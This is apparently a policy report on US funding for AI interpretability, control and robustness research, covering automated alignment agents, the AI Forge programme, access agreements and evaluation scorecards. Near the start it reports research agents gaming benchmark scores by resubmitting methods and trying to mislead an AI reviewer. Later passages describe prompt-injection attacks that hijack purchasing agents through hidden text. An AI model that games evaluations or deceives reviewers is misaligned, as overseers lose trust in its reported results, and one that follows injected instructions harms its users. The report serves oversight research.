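A model that rose from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1, so its share was 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. For three benchmarks, that is the cube root of the shares multiplied together. A method with shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0 would have an ordinary average of 0.43 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent could not succeed by ignoring one benchmark.

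The best methods beat the untrained model on a separate benchmark for all ten faults, and usually did so in longer conversations and on larger models too. Chen and colleagues had also asked the 28 human researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, allowing each up to eight hours. For all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving new groups of agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

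The comparison favours the agents because they could try about 150 methods for a fault and keep the best, while the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. With so many attempts, some high scores are partly luck. The researchers also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score. In eight attempts, the agents tried to mislead the AI reviewer.

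More importantly, the agents needed people to define success. Chen and colleagues checked the benchmarks extensively, and when the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. Many safety questions have no good benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research on such questions could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. One example would be a false explanation of why an agent placed a tenfold order.

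The study therefore changes the estimate for computing more than the estimate for people. Running an agent all year would cost about $35,000 for the model and $26,000 for one H200. Five agents for each of 30 projects would add about $9 million, raising the budget from $53 million to about $62 million. Teams could then test many more methods for blocking hidden instructions, where success is easy to measure. But they would still need people to build new benchmarks and check surprising results, so an agency should not plan for fewer than 180 researchers yet. It might hire more testing specialists and fewer people to run experiments.

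Anthropic also sells the model that did the work, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study. The code is public and the small target models are open, so a university could do this cheaply. Chen and colleagues' early attempt to use Claude Sonnet 5 on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 would be much harder to repeat, because outsiders don't have that version. The attempt brought the unfinished model's score on an alignment test to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

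### Proposals for much larger sums

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They argued that safety research was far behind and made up only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications.

A third of the federal total for 2025 would be about $1.4 billion. If all of it went on staff at $250,000 each, it would pay for about 5,600 people, more than nine times the estimated number working in the whole field in 2025. Safety and ethical use cover more than interpretability, control and robustness, but the government could still hardly find so many qualified people quickly. Agencies would also be tempted to reach the target by relabelling projects, such as by counting medical AI as ethical use. The proposal suits companies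 better, because they already employ machine-learning experts and own the models and chips. Funding set as a share of their spending would also rise automatically when they spend more on making models capable.

In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI recommended that yearly federal spending on non-defence AI research reach $32 billion by fiscal 2026, according to *AI Startups Raised $242 Billion in One Quarter* (Griffin, 2026). That is nearly ten times the 2025 figure. The commission wanted the United States to stay ahead of rival countries in AI as a whole, so interpretability, control and robustness might have received very little even if Congress had followed its advice.

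Coefficient Giving says it is growing rapidly because transformative AI may arrive soon. According to Manifund, in September 2026 it invited founders to start new safety organisations, with $20 million to more than $200 million available for those ready to grow. Advertising for founders at this scale suggests that it probably has more money than good projects to fund.

For a university programme on interpretability, control and robustness, $50 million to $90 million a year is an easier starting budget to defend than $1.4 billion. The agency could raise it when it has to turn down good proposals. If powerful AI arrives within a few years, doctoral students starting now may finish too late to help, so the agency should spend any extra money first on shared tests, computing and retraining experienced engineers.

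## Choosing funding arrangements and coordinating agencies, universities and companies

An agency with $50 million a year for interpretability, control and robustness has to decide what kind of award to offer. A three-year grant and a one-year contract attract different researchers and lead them to attempt different projects, even for the same stated problem. The agency also needs universities for their researchers and companies for their models. AI Forge, the American programme for the three areas, is intended to bring universities and companies together.

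### Matching the award to the problem

Most of NSF's research money goes to professors and small teams. They propose a topic, outside scientists review it, and the award usually pays a few students for about three years. NSF then has little control over the work, because it lets grant holders change their methods as they learn more. This freedom suits basic research on how models represent and combine concepts, where nobody can describe the result in advance.

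A research institute gets more money for longer. NSF's AI institutes typically receive up to $20 million over five years. *All AI News and AI Intelligence*, a news round-up, reports that the Army is giving a smaller award, $7.5 million over five years, to a team led by the University of Maryland to study what AI can learn from star-shaped brain cells. An institute can employ engineers who maintain a collection of flawed models after the student who built it has graduated. But an institute is slow to change direction. One founded in 2023 to develop sparse autoencoders would have been less than halfway through its funding when Google DeepMind turned away from them.

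DARPA's programme managers set targets and can stop paying a team that misses them. This works well for containment, where different teams may have to build parts that fit together.

NSF has recently begun to adopt some of DARPA's methods. Its X-Labs programme uses "other transaction authority", which lets an agency negotiate contracts outside most of the usual federal rules. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, reports that a team can receive up to $1.5 million in an initial phase and up to $50 million a year afterwards. Applicants send eight pages and, if invited, defend their idea in person before judges who ignore the written proposal. This reduces the advantage of polished writing but probably helps confident speakers.

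A single X-Lab funded at the maximum would use nearly all the $53 million a year estimated earlier for 30 projects. An X-Lab therefore makes sense only for something that small teams cannot build, such as a permanent centre with attack teams, secret test models and enough computing to repeat other people's experiments.

A funder that offers a prize pays only for success, so it does not have to guess which method will work. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could finish a desert course of about 140 miles, and none got further than about seven miles. Five vehicles finished the next year's race, and Stanford's won $2 million. A prize is of little use when nobody can check the answer, but it would suit the search for planted flaws, because the organisers know the answers and can score every method in the same way. They would have to give entrants computing credits,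 or rich teams would have a large advantage.

Government scientists can do work that a company would not entrust to a university, such as testing an unreleased model, and can continue it for years. But in-house research depends on keeping good staff, and the American testing centre, CAISI, has struggled to keep a director. Chris Fall left the post in July 2026 after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

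| Arrangement | Usual length | Who can change the direction | What the funder can check | Suitable problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator grant | About three years | The professor | Papers and yearly reports | How models represent concepts |
| Research institute | Five years | The institute's director | Regular reviews | Shared test models and training researchers |
| DARPA programme | Two to four years | The programme manager | Milestones | Containment |
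| X-Lab | Negotiable | Depends on the contract | Milestones in the contract | A large testing centre |
| Prize | Until the deadline | Each team | The final result | Finding planted flaws |
| In-house research | No fixed end | The agency | Everything | Unreleased models and secret attacks |

An agency can also share the cost with a foundation. In 2023 NSF opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million grant programme, with support from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It excluded proposals that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance, such as accuracy. This was a sensible response to the worry that safety research makes models more capable. The foundation benefited from NSF's reviewers and the agency's standing with professors. But like the companies that back Britain's Alignment Project, it might have spent its share on safety without the partnership.

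Companies can contribute equipment as well as money. *AI, Statistics, STEM, and a Symposium* reports that Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell are among those planning to support participants in NSF's $100 million programme for up to ten regional computing hubs. This support creates little conflict of interest, since a researcher can study a model's flaws on any company's chips, but the conflict is more serious when the donor also owns the model being studied.

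### How AI Forge selects projects

AI Forge combines features of several of these arrangements. DARPA developed it with NSF, and universities lead the research, but the projects are as short as prize contests and end with a demonstration.

Officials and eight frontier AI companies agreed on the research challenges at the January 2026 workshop, and DARPA also consulted the people who wrote the Action Plan. On 1 June DARPA asked universities what they could do. It required a single response from each university, approved by a senior administrator, and told those unwilling to share their intellectual property not to take part (DARPA, *AI Forge Program*, 2026). The research office at the University of Colorado Boulder gathered information from staff and prepared a joint answer, according to the university's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*. DARPA received nearly 130 responses in three weeks.

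Riverside Research, a nonprofit that works mainly on national security, administers the programme. It invites proposals from members of the AI Forge forum, which had 129 institutions in August. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages. A governing council picks some of the teams to present at a Pitch Day, then chooses the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. Its team has 12 months to do the research and demonstrate the results to the council.

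Subcontracting could save time because DARPA needs a contract only with Riverside Research. In June DARPA asked universities whether they had ever signed such a subcontract within 30 days of selection. That deadline is demanding because university lawyers have to check the publication and intellectual property terms.

According to AI Forge, the leader of each project must spend at least 20% of their time on it, and teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence such as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and change the software. Open licensing suits the programme's pre-competitive aim because every company can use a good monitoring method without negotiating for it.

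DARPA's June announcement mentioned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the first round capped each project at $1.5 million, not counting computing. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy*, a copy of a Pentagon press release from October 2026, lists $40 million for AI Forge among joint interests with NSF. That would pay for 26 projects at the cap if all of it went to universities. The Pentagon did not say how many years the money covers or how much of it comes from NSF.

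### No announced awards by late November

The deadline for the first round was 24 August, according to Granted AI. By late November, AI Forge had not announced any winners or named any member companies, though it may have chosen teams and still be negotiating with them. The forum's site still listed 23 October as the date for the second-round schedule.

The Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, has agreements with eight companies to use their technology on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. These may not be the same eight companies as those from the workshop, which are not named. Selling a model to the armed forces also does not oblige a company to let professors study it.

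AI Forge has not been especially fast so far. The Department of Energy asked for applications to its Genesis Mission in March 2026 and announced 278 awards on 22 July, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *5 projects at UW–Madison aimed at transforming science and energy with AI*. AI Forge had a harder task because it also had to set up a forum and arrange access to companies' models. The second round will be a better test of its speed, because most of that work should be complete by then.

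### What a team can finish in a year

Twelve months is long enough to test whether an existing monitor works on a new kind of agent, but too short for most basic research. A professor may need several months to find a doctoral student for the project, and the student will need support for years after the project ends. One-year projects therefore favour teams that already have staff and a method that almost works.

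The final demonstration increases this pressure. DARPA's self-driving vehicle project of the 1980s suffered because its engineers chose whatever would get them through the next public trial. An AI Forge team has only one demonstration, which is better, but it still has a reason to choose a task that can show visible success by the end of the year. The council could reduce the problem by accepting a well-documented failure as a good result.

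An advantage of short projects is that an agency can stop after a year if companies have solved the problem, as ARIA did with its AI training work. The simplest remedy is to keep the one-year projects and let the best teams apply to NSF for another three years. That would combine DARPA's quick start with NSF's longer support, but NSF would need to set the money aside before the first projects finish, or researchers will move to other work while they wait.

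The programme revises its challenges about every six months. For the second round, it reduced them from 15 to nine and put them under four headings, according to *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* by GovSignals, the company that runs the forum's site. The new fourth heading, AI assurance, now includes checking scientific results that go beyond human expertise, which fits better there than under interpretability. The revision also added control of AI systems that do research on their own, a subject that has become more pressing.

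A team that loses in one round can resubmit only if its idea still matches a challenge in the next. A university that spends the summer preparing a project on continual learning may find that no challenge on the autumn list fits it. DARPA could keep a few basic questions fixed for three years and revise the rest twice a year. Researchers would then know which subjects are safe to build a team around.

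### Who cannot take part

Limiting each of the 129 institutions to one abstract would give reviewers at most 645 pages to read, excluding attachments. That saves a lot of work, but it moves an important choice from expert reviewers to university administrators, who may know little about AI. Researchers can join another university's team without using up their own university's place, which reduces the effect of the limit. Still, it would be better to allow each institution one abstract in each of the four research areas, which would produce at most 516 abstracts, or 2,580 pages, each cycle.

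The rules exclude national laboratories and other government-sponsored research centres, even as partners. For example, a Carnegie Mellon professor's AI Forge team cannot include staff from the university's own Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre with long experience of defence software. DARPA seems to have changed its position. In June it asked universities to list their agreements with such centres, which could supply engineers for research that needs a lot of computing.

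Excluding national laboratories from AI Forge protects universities from competitors with more staff and equipment and directs the money towards training students. The Department of Energy, by contrast, gave 87 of its 278 Genesis Mission awards to national laboratories. AI Forge could get most of the benefit of both approaches by having universities lead and letting laboratories join as unpaid or minor partners.

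Only American citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead an AI Forge project. Someone on an H-1B visa, which many foreign professors hold when they start work in the United States, can be a technical lead but not the official lead. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a written justification and two identity documents. DARPA has to approve them before the team enters the pitch phase.

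These rules could exclude much of the field's talent, since foreign students on temporary visas earn more than half of American doctorates in computer science. Students can still take part with approval, but a few weeks' delay is a significant setback in a 12-month project, and some professors will avoid it by choosing citizens. The security benefit is also unclear for much of the work. AI Forge funds unclassified research and wants teams to release the results openly, so a foreign government could read them anyway.

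The case for checking people is stronger when they will handle a company's unpublished model or learn about unrepaired flaws. The agency could match the checks to what each person can access. A doctoral student who trains probes on an open model would need no checks beyond the university's own, while someone who studies the internals of a frontier model would need thorough checks.

### What companies get from the forum

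DARPA tells companies that AI Forge will help them gain credibility in national security and "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems". It also offers them help from university researchers. In return, universities hope to get models and computing they could not otherwise afford.

The offer creates a conflict of interest. Companies know more than anyone about how their models fail, so it would be wasteful to design tests without them. But if officials use those tests to approve AI systems, the same companies will have to pass them. A company may honestly prefer a test that suits its own design, or doubt the value of research that could embarrass it. Because the workshop aimed for consensus, a single company may have been able to keep an awkward subject off the list of challenges, although the list does include tests that a model cannot easily cheat.

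The governing council could limit this conflict or make it worse. AI Forge's site lists 13 government sponsors but not the council's members. Advice from companies on the challenges is probably worth the risk. Letting a company's employees help choose who studies its model, or judge the final demonstration, would be harder to defend. The council should publish its membership and require members to withdraw from such decisions.

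Universities also risk losing researchers to companies. In June they agreed that DARPA could show their responses to companies that join the forum. The responses list each university's relevant researchers and what each group can do, so a company could use them to recruit. DARPA wants people to move between universities and companies, but a professor who loses two students to a company partway through a one-year project may not finish it.

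### How DARPA, NSF and CAISSI divide the work

DARPA provides AI Forge's programme manager, Matthew Marge, and its contact with the armed forces. NSF knows the universities and funds them over longer periods. The testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), is supposed to be industry's main government contact. According to NIST, its tasks include making voluntary agreements with AI companies, running unclassified tests of dangerous abilities, and working with other agencies on how to evaluate models. The obvious division would be for DARPA to manage the projects, NSF to support the basic research that follows, and CAISSI to arrange access and turn results into standards. The three agencies have described the programme as a joint effort but have not published an agreement that assigns these jobs.

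AI Forge, CAISSI and DARPA could easily duplicate each other's work on evaluation. AI Forge seeks tests that predict how agents will behave, CAISSI develops methods for testing agents, and DARPA's SABER programme tests AI in military vehicles. CAISSI also looks for backdoors in foreign models, while AI Forge asks universities how to detect backdoors in any model. Some duplication is useful, because two teams that use different methods and get the same answer provide better evidence than one. It becomes wasteful when the teams do not know about each other or each builds its own test suite.

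Gaps are more likely in work that nobody considers part of their job. The sponsors are mostly military and intelligence bodies, and none is a health agency. Hospitals may benefit from research on military supply agents, but no sponsor is mainly concerned with civilian hospitals. The Department of Energy is also missing, although it has supercomputers and national laboratories and CAISSI is supposed to coordinate with it. No agency has a clear duty to maintain a test suite after the 12 months of funding for the team that built it run out.

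The Federation of American Scientists suggested that every agency doing AI research help write the strategic plan and explain what it could best contribute. That would be a good way to find gaps, but the White House has not published the plan.

Jamison (2026) reports in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* that NSF is creating an operations centre for the National AI Research Resource under the University of California, San Diego, and the University of Texas at Austin. The centre could host AI Forge's software and test models after the projects end, if NSF gave it the money and staff.

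### Who can settle a dispute

Suppose an AI Forge team discovers how to make several companies' agents ignore their spending limits. The researchers want to publish, DARPA wants to keep the details from enemies, and CAISSI wants to give the companies time to fix their models. The governing council chooses projects, but its public role does not include settling disagreements between agencies. DARPA is part of the Pentagon, CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department, and NSF is part of neither. The Pentagon and NSF agreed in October to work together on AI Forge and other subjects "consistent with each organization’s authorities", so neither can give the other orders.

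Only the White House has authority over all three, and several of its officials could claim the job of coordinating them. OSTP coordinates science policy, and OMB can change an agency's budget request. In October, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. Clayton leads the new Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

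The White House has also become more closely involved with CAISSI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as a reason. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

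Informal coordination by the White House may speed up decisions and give a small centre more influence. But the White House also wants American companies to succeed, so it may be tempted to hold back a finding that would hurt one of them. This would be hard to detect under an informal arrangement, because outsiders cannot tell who made a decision. The agencies could settle most disputes in advance with a short public agreement. NSF could make the final decision on scientific quality, DARPA on whether a team has met its milestones, and CAISI on how long to delay publishing a dangerous flaw. OSTP would then decide only the remaining cases and give its reasons in writing.

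### What an access agreement must cover

AI Forge promises universities access to frontier models. The first round provides this access through cloud services, and applicants estimate how much computing or how many "model credits" they need. Credits for ordinary use would be enough for many robustness tests, but they would not help a team that needs to examine the model's internals. An access agreement therefore has to specify what researchers may do with the model.

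| Depth of access | Research it allows | Main risk to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid use | Repeating tasks, counting failures and testing attacks | Bad publicity |
| Use without the normal filters, with the full written reasoning | Testing the model apart from its safeguards, and testing monitors | Dangerous answers leak, or rivals copy the reasoning |
| Reading activations | Training probes and sparse autoencoders | Researchers learn about the design |
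| Changing activations or training the model further | Testing causes and planting flaws | An unsafe version leaks |
| A copy of the whole model | Almost any experiment | Theft of the model |

Few projects need the last row. A company could keep its model on its own computers and let researchers send in programs that read or change activations, with limits on what they can take out. That protects the model better than trusting a university's security, but the company would see which experiments a team is running. A team checking the company's safety claims may not want the company to know about its experiments in advance. An outside body such as CAISSI could run the computers instead, though it would need more money and staff.

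AI Forge wants teams to release their tools under open licences, but a company may regard a probe or sparse autoencoder trained on its model as a trade secret. The agreement should settle this before work begins. One reasonable compromise is to publish the training code and a version of the tool that works on an open model, and keep the version for the company's model private.

Freedom to publish is the most important term for the public. A company can reasonably ask to see a paper 30 days in advance and remove details that would help attackers or reveal its design, but it should not be able to block the conclusion or delay it indefinitely. What the agreement allows researchers to examine matters as much as the company's right of review. After the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators could examine the agents' behaviour but not whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the right to publish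 would not have helped them assess the safeguards.

Researchers also need permission to attack the model, because companies' terms of use often forbid it. Without a written exception, the company could close a team's accounts once its attacks begin to work. In return, the team should report serious flaws privately and give the company a fixed time to respond, commonly 90 days in software security. The team should also warn other companies, since an attack on one model often works on others. CAISSI could pass on these warnings. According to NIST, it has issued guidance on preparing for incidents in training and evaluation, so it still gives companies some public advice despite reports that it has stopped publishing its research.

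Companies and universities should use standard agreements. If eight companies each negotiated separately with 129 universities, they could need more than 1,000 contracts. Eight agreements that any AI Forge university could join would be much quicker to negotiate, and the programme would have more bargaining power than a single professor. A company could still refuse, because participation is voluntary. The government could offer a purchase contract to companies that accept, but it would have to offer them all the same terms.

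Finally, companies replace their models often and may withdraw one before a 12-month project on it ends. The team may then have to start again, and nobody will be able to repeat its experiments. The agreement should require the company to keep the exact version available until the project ends, and perhaps for another year so that others can check the results. The programme should pay to keep the old model running. If a company has to withdraw a model early because it is dangerous, the company should at least preserve a copy and let researchers finish their most important tests in an isolated environment.

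## Checking whether a plan is being carried out

Once the agencies have signed their access agreements and the first university teams have started work, officials can report on inputs, outputs and outcomes. Inputs are what a government puts into research, such as the $40 million that the Pentagon lists for AI Forge. Outputs are what researchers produce, such as AuditBench, the collection of 56 models with planted flaws. Outcomes are changes outside the research itself, such as the more helpful chatbots that resulted when companies adopted training on human feedback.

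A plan's outputs can all be delivered without changing anything in practice. Suppose an agency promises ten papers, a workshop and a free program that removes hidden instructions from suppliers' catalogues before a hospital's AI purchasing agent reads them. The teams deliver everything on time, and the agency accurately reports 100% completion. But the program slows the agent so much that the agent's vendor never installs it, and the agent still follows instructions hidden in white text on a white page.

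Officials have understandable reasons to count outputs such as papers. Research teams control their own papers and publish them within a budget cycle or two, while outcomes can take years and depend on companies that the agency does not control.

### What the Wilson Center counted

The most complete check of the Action Plan so far, by the Wilson Center, is mainly a count of outputs. The Center looked for public evidence on each of the plan's 103 recommendations up to 27 August 2026, and counted seven with a completed public output, 54 partly implemented, nine in progress and 33 that it could not verify. By this count, the government had at least partly carried out 59% of the recommendations and completed 7%, so an official and a critic could truthfully give different accounts of its progress.

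Issuing a document scores well under this method because it leaves public evidence and needs nobody else's cooperation. For example, the White House science office, OSTP, asked the public in September 2025 which regulations hold back AI, as the Action Plan had directed. The plan's proposed markets for computing power are harder to deliver, and the Wilson Center found that the federal government had not created any.

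The federal testing centre, CAISI, for example, has outputs but no known outcomes. It published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. With its British counterpart, it also published a preliminary assessment of the cyber-attack capabilities of a third, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use these findings when they buy AI or protect infrastructure. However, an agency may have rejected a model because of the findings without announcing it.

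For the same reason, the 33 unverifiable recommendations are not necessarily failures. The Wilson Center acknowledges that some work may not be public, which is especially likely where the military or intelligence agencies are involved.

Other reviewers would have reached different totals. Stanford's HAI institute tracked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and marked a requirement as implemented only if there was enough public evidence besides the White House's own fact sheet. It listed partly completed requirements as "in progress", where most of the Wilson Center's 54 would probably belong. The number of recommendations is also uncertain. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted "more than 90" in a commentary published by ETO, the centre's data project.

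The Wilson Center's written review gives no status for interpretability, control or robustness, but other public records show roughly where they stand. The recommendation for a DARPA-led programme led to AI Forge, which listed no active projects or published outcomes on 26 August and had announced no awards by late November. A reviewer who counts launches could still mark that recommendation as complete. The other recommendation was to give the three areas priority in the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which the White House had not published by the end of October. The public consultation on that plan began before the Action Plan came out, so it is weak evidence that officials are carrying out the recommendation.

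### What the official checks can see

Congress can pass laws requiring reports, such as the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026). Officials meet this requirement by describing what they intend to do, and they don't have to show what earlier research achieved. They can also miss a legal deadline without much consequence, as happened with the three-year update of the AI research plan.

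The yearly federal supplement on computing research reports funding, but not separately for the three areas. NSF's budget request doesn't separate them either, because it divides AI spending by scientific directorate. The totals also vary by source. For fiscal 2024, *New Report Shows Increasing Investments by Federal Government Entities in Artificial Intelligence* (Petersen, 2024) relayed an official figure of $3.1 billion requested for AI research, while GAO, Congress's audit office, gave $1.9 billion. The smaller figure probably leaves out research in other subjects that also advances AI. An official who compared one year's narrow figure with the next year's broad one could report a large increase that never happened.

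GAO can see much more than outsiders because it can examine agencies' records and interview their staff. In one report, it counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in force in July 2025 and ten executive-branch groups that oversee or advise on AI. That report was meant to identify the requirements and groups, not to test whether agencies had complied. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) did assess performance, and found that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. GAO publishes the status of each recommendation and keeps it "open" until it confirms what the agency has done.

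But GAO cannot force an agency to act. FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI* reports that OSTP disagreed when GAO recommended that it tell agencies about their status as regulators with AI duties. Another limitation is that these GAO reports examine how agencies buy and govern AI, not whether research on making it safe has worked. GAO's review of nanotechnology, which found mislabelled projects, is a better model. A congressional committee could ask for the same kind of review of interpretability, control and robustness.

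Hearings make officials answer in public, but what Congress learns depends largely on who testifies. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the Action Plan on 10 September 2025, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). That was seven weeks after the plan's release, too early to ask about results. At the House hearing in January 2026, the only witness was Michael Kratsios, whose office led the writing of the plan and oversees its implementation. The House Science Committee prepared general questions, such as which recommendations mattered most and how Congress could help, but none about what any agency had spent on the three areas. Kratsios was again the only witness in July, when lawmakers questioned him about cuts to research, as Kovac reported. A committee would learn more if it also heard from a researcher who had applied to AI Forge and an expert who had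 tried to break a publicly funded defence.

Outside reviewers can criticise a plan more freely but have less information about it. Bloomberg Law's *White House's AI Action Plan Fails to Say Who Will Do the Work* (2025) called the plan vague two weeks after its release. CSET has since built a tracker that lists who is responsible for each provision, who supports them and what type of action it needs, so a committee can use it to decide whom to call as a witness. The National AI Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts legally required to advise the President, recommended priorities to the new administration in a draft report in January 2025. Such recommendations are useful before a plan exists, but they don't check its results.

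None of these bodies normally tests the technology. GAO's auditors can establish that a team delivered a defence, but someone with different skills has to find out whether it works.

### A scorecard for one programme

The public cannot yet measure AI Forge's progress, because the 15 challenges in its guide have no baselines, numerical targets or dates. DARPA intends to judge success by new techniques and by a lasting partnership with "shared tools, common standards, and credible, verifiable benchmarks". Most of these are outputs. DARPA may put stricter targets in the contracts, but outsiders could use them only if DARPA published them.

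A scorecard can fit on one page. In the invented programme below, four university teams have a year to build a defence that stops hidden instructions in suppliers' documents from hijacking AI purchasing agents.

| | Set in January 2027 | Found in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $6 million | $5.9 million |
| Outputs | Eight papers and one free tool | Eleven papers and one free tool |
| Baseline | Attackers hijack an unprotected agent in 30 of 50 scenarios | No change |
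| Milestone | Attackers hijack the protected agent in at most 5 of 50 scenarios, and it completes at least 95% of legitimate orders | 24 of 50 scenarios; 97% of legitimate orders |
| Independent tester | An attack team with no other money from the programme | Same team as for the baseline |
| Test date | 1 December | 1 December |
| Stopping rule | Stop if attackers succeed in more than 15 scenarios; allow one six-month extension for 6 to 15 | Stop |

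The programme did very well on outputs, producing over a third more papers than promised, but attackers still succeeded in nearly half the scenarios. The fall from 30 successful attacks to 24 may be luck. If the testers drew 50 new scenarios at random each time, two tests of the same unprotected agent would differ by six or more successful attacks about a quarter of the time.

The agency should therefore stop paying for this defence, although it could still fund the teams to try something else. It should also publish the failure so that other teams do not repeat it. In January the agency allowed for teams needing more time by offering an extension to any defence that came reasonably close. The teams might still object that another six months would have been enough, and they could be right, but without a rule, a manager who likes them can extend the project every year.

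A stopping rule also protects researchers if the agency commits to ending awards early only for the reasons in the rule. The White House budget office has proposed letting agencies terminate awards that no longer serve "agency priorities", according to the Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?*. Under such a policy, a team could pass its test and still lose its funding, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an award ended because the research failed or because politics changed.

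### Warning signs in public records

Relabelled projects are the easiest problem to miss. An outsider can search NSF's public award database for projects that started before the new programme they belong to, or whose summaries nearly match that of an older award. Searching by keyword alone is unreliable because official vocabulary changes. By October 2026, NSF's *Super Intelligence* page described the agency as a major funder of "SI research", so someone who counted only "AI" projects might see a fall caused by the new name. The new name is not evidence that NSF relabelled any particular project to make a programme look larger.

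Outsiders need to keep dated copies of programme documents to detect changes to targets. Regular revisions like AI Forge's are sensible in a fast-moving field. A revision is suspicious if it lowers a threshold or extends a deadline shortly before or after a test, especially without an explanation. The Human Genome Project changed its targets too, but it published the new ones and later presented its results alongside them.

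A benchmark paper's author list and funding statement usually show whether the people being tested wrote the test. If a team reports a good result only on its own benchmark, a funder should wait for a result on a test someone else wrote. AI Forge has a milder version of this problem, because its governing council both chooses the projects and watches the final demonstrations. Council members may be reluctant to conclude that they chose badly, so someone else should run the tests.

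Comparing press releases with award notices can reveal money that an agency has announced but not awarded. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission had no such gap. In July 2026 the University of Wisconsin–Madison published the leaders, subjects and size of its five Genesis Mission awards, which were $500,000 to $750,000 each for nine months. By late November, almost six months after AI Forge's press release, no award notices had appeared. That could be an ordinary delay, but it would be more worrying if the second round opened before the first round's winners were public. AI Forge's awards may also be harder for outsiders to trace than NSF grants, because universities will receive the money as subcontractors.

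### When companies might have done it anyway

Even a clear improvement does not show that public money caused it. Suppose attackers could hijack commercial purchasing agents in 30 of 50 scenarios before a programme began and in 8 three years later. If agents that never used the publicly funded defence also improved, to 12 scenarios, then by a simple comparison the defence accounts for 4 of the 22 scenarios in which attacks no longer succeed.

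That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Companies that adopted the defence may have been more careful about security in general, which would make the defence look more effective than it is. Other companies may have copied its ideas without using its code, which would hide some of its benefit. Open licences make such copying more likely, so it is harder to prove the effect of a programme that shares its results widely.

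A comparison of research teams would be easier to arrange. Reviewers could identify 20 proposals of about equal quality and fund ten chosen by lottery, so that the funded teams would not start with better proposals, as they usually do. If six funded teams and only three unfunded ones solved their problem, the grants probably helped, although a gap at least that large in the funded teams' favour would appear nearly one time in five even if the grants made no difference. A programme as small as AI Forge would have to combine several rounds to be confident. Its rules would also make the two groups harder to compare, because unsuccessful universities can apply again six months later and everyone can use the winners' tools.

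The lottery could show whether grants help teams finish research they would otherwise have dropped or delayed, but not whether a company would have solved the same problem by itself, because there are only a few leading AI companies and all of them can read the results. This matters for AI Forge, which DARPA says "hypothesizes" that shared research can speed up the adoption of AI innovations by companies and federal agencies. DARPA also wants to make it easier for AI companies to invest in the three areas. If they do, DARPA could count that as a success, but a critic could count it as proof that the companies never needed the help.

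Dates and records can partly settle that argument. If a company's engineers use a university team's code or cite its paper, the public research probably contributed. If the company published a similar method before the team finished, it probably did not need the publicly funded work. Before making awards, an agency could also ask independent forecasters how likely companies are to solve each problem within two years without public money. For the problems it decided not to fund, it could later compare the forecasts with what companies solved. Those problems would be an imperfect guide to the funded ones, since the agency presumably left some out because it expected companies to solve them.
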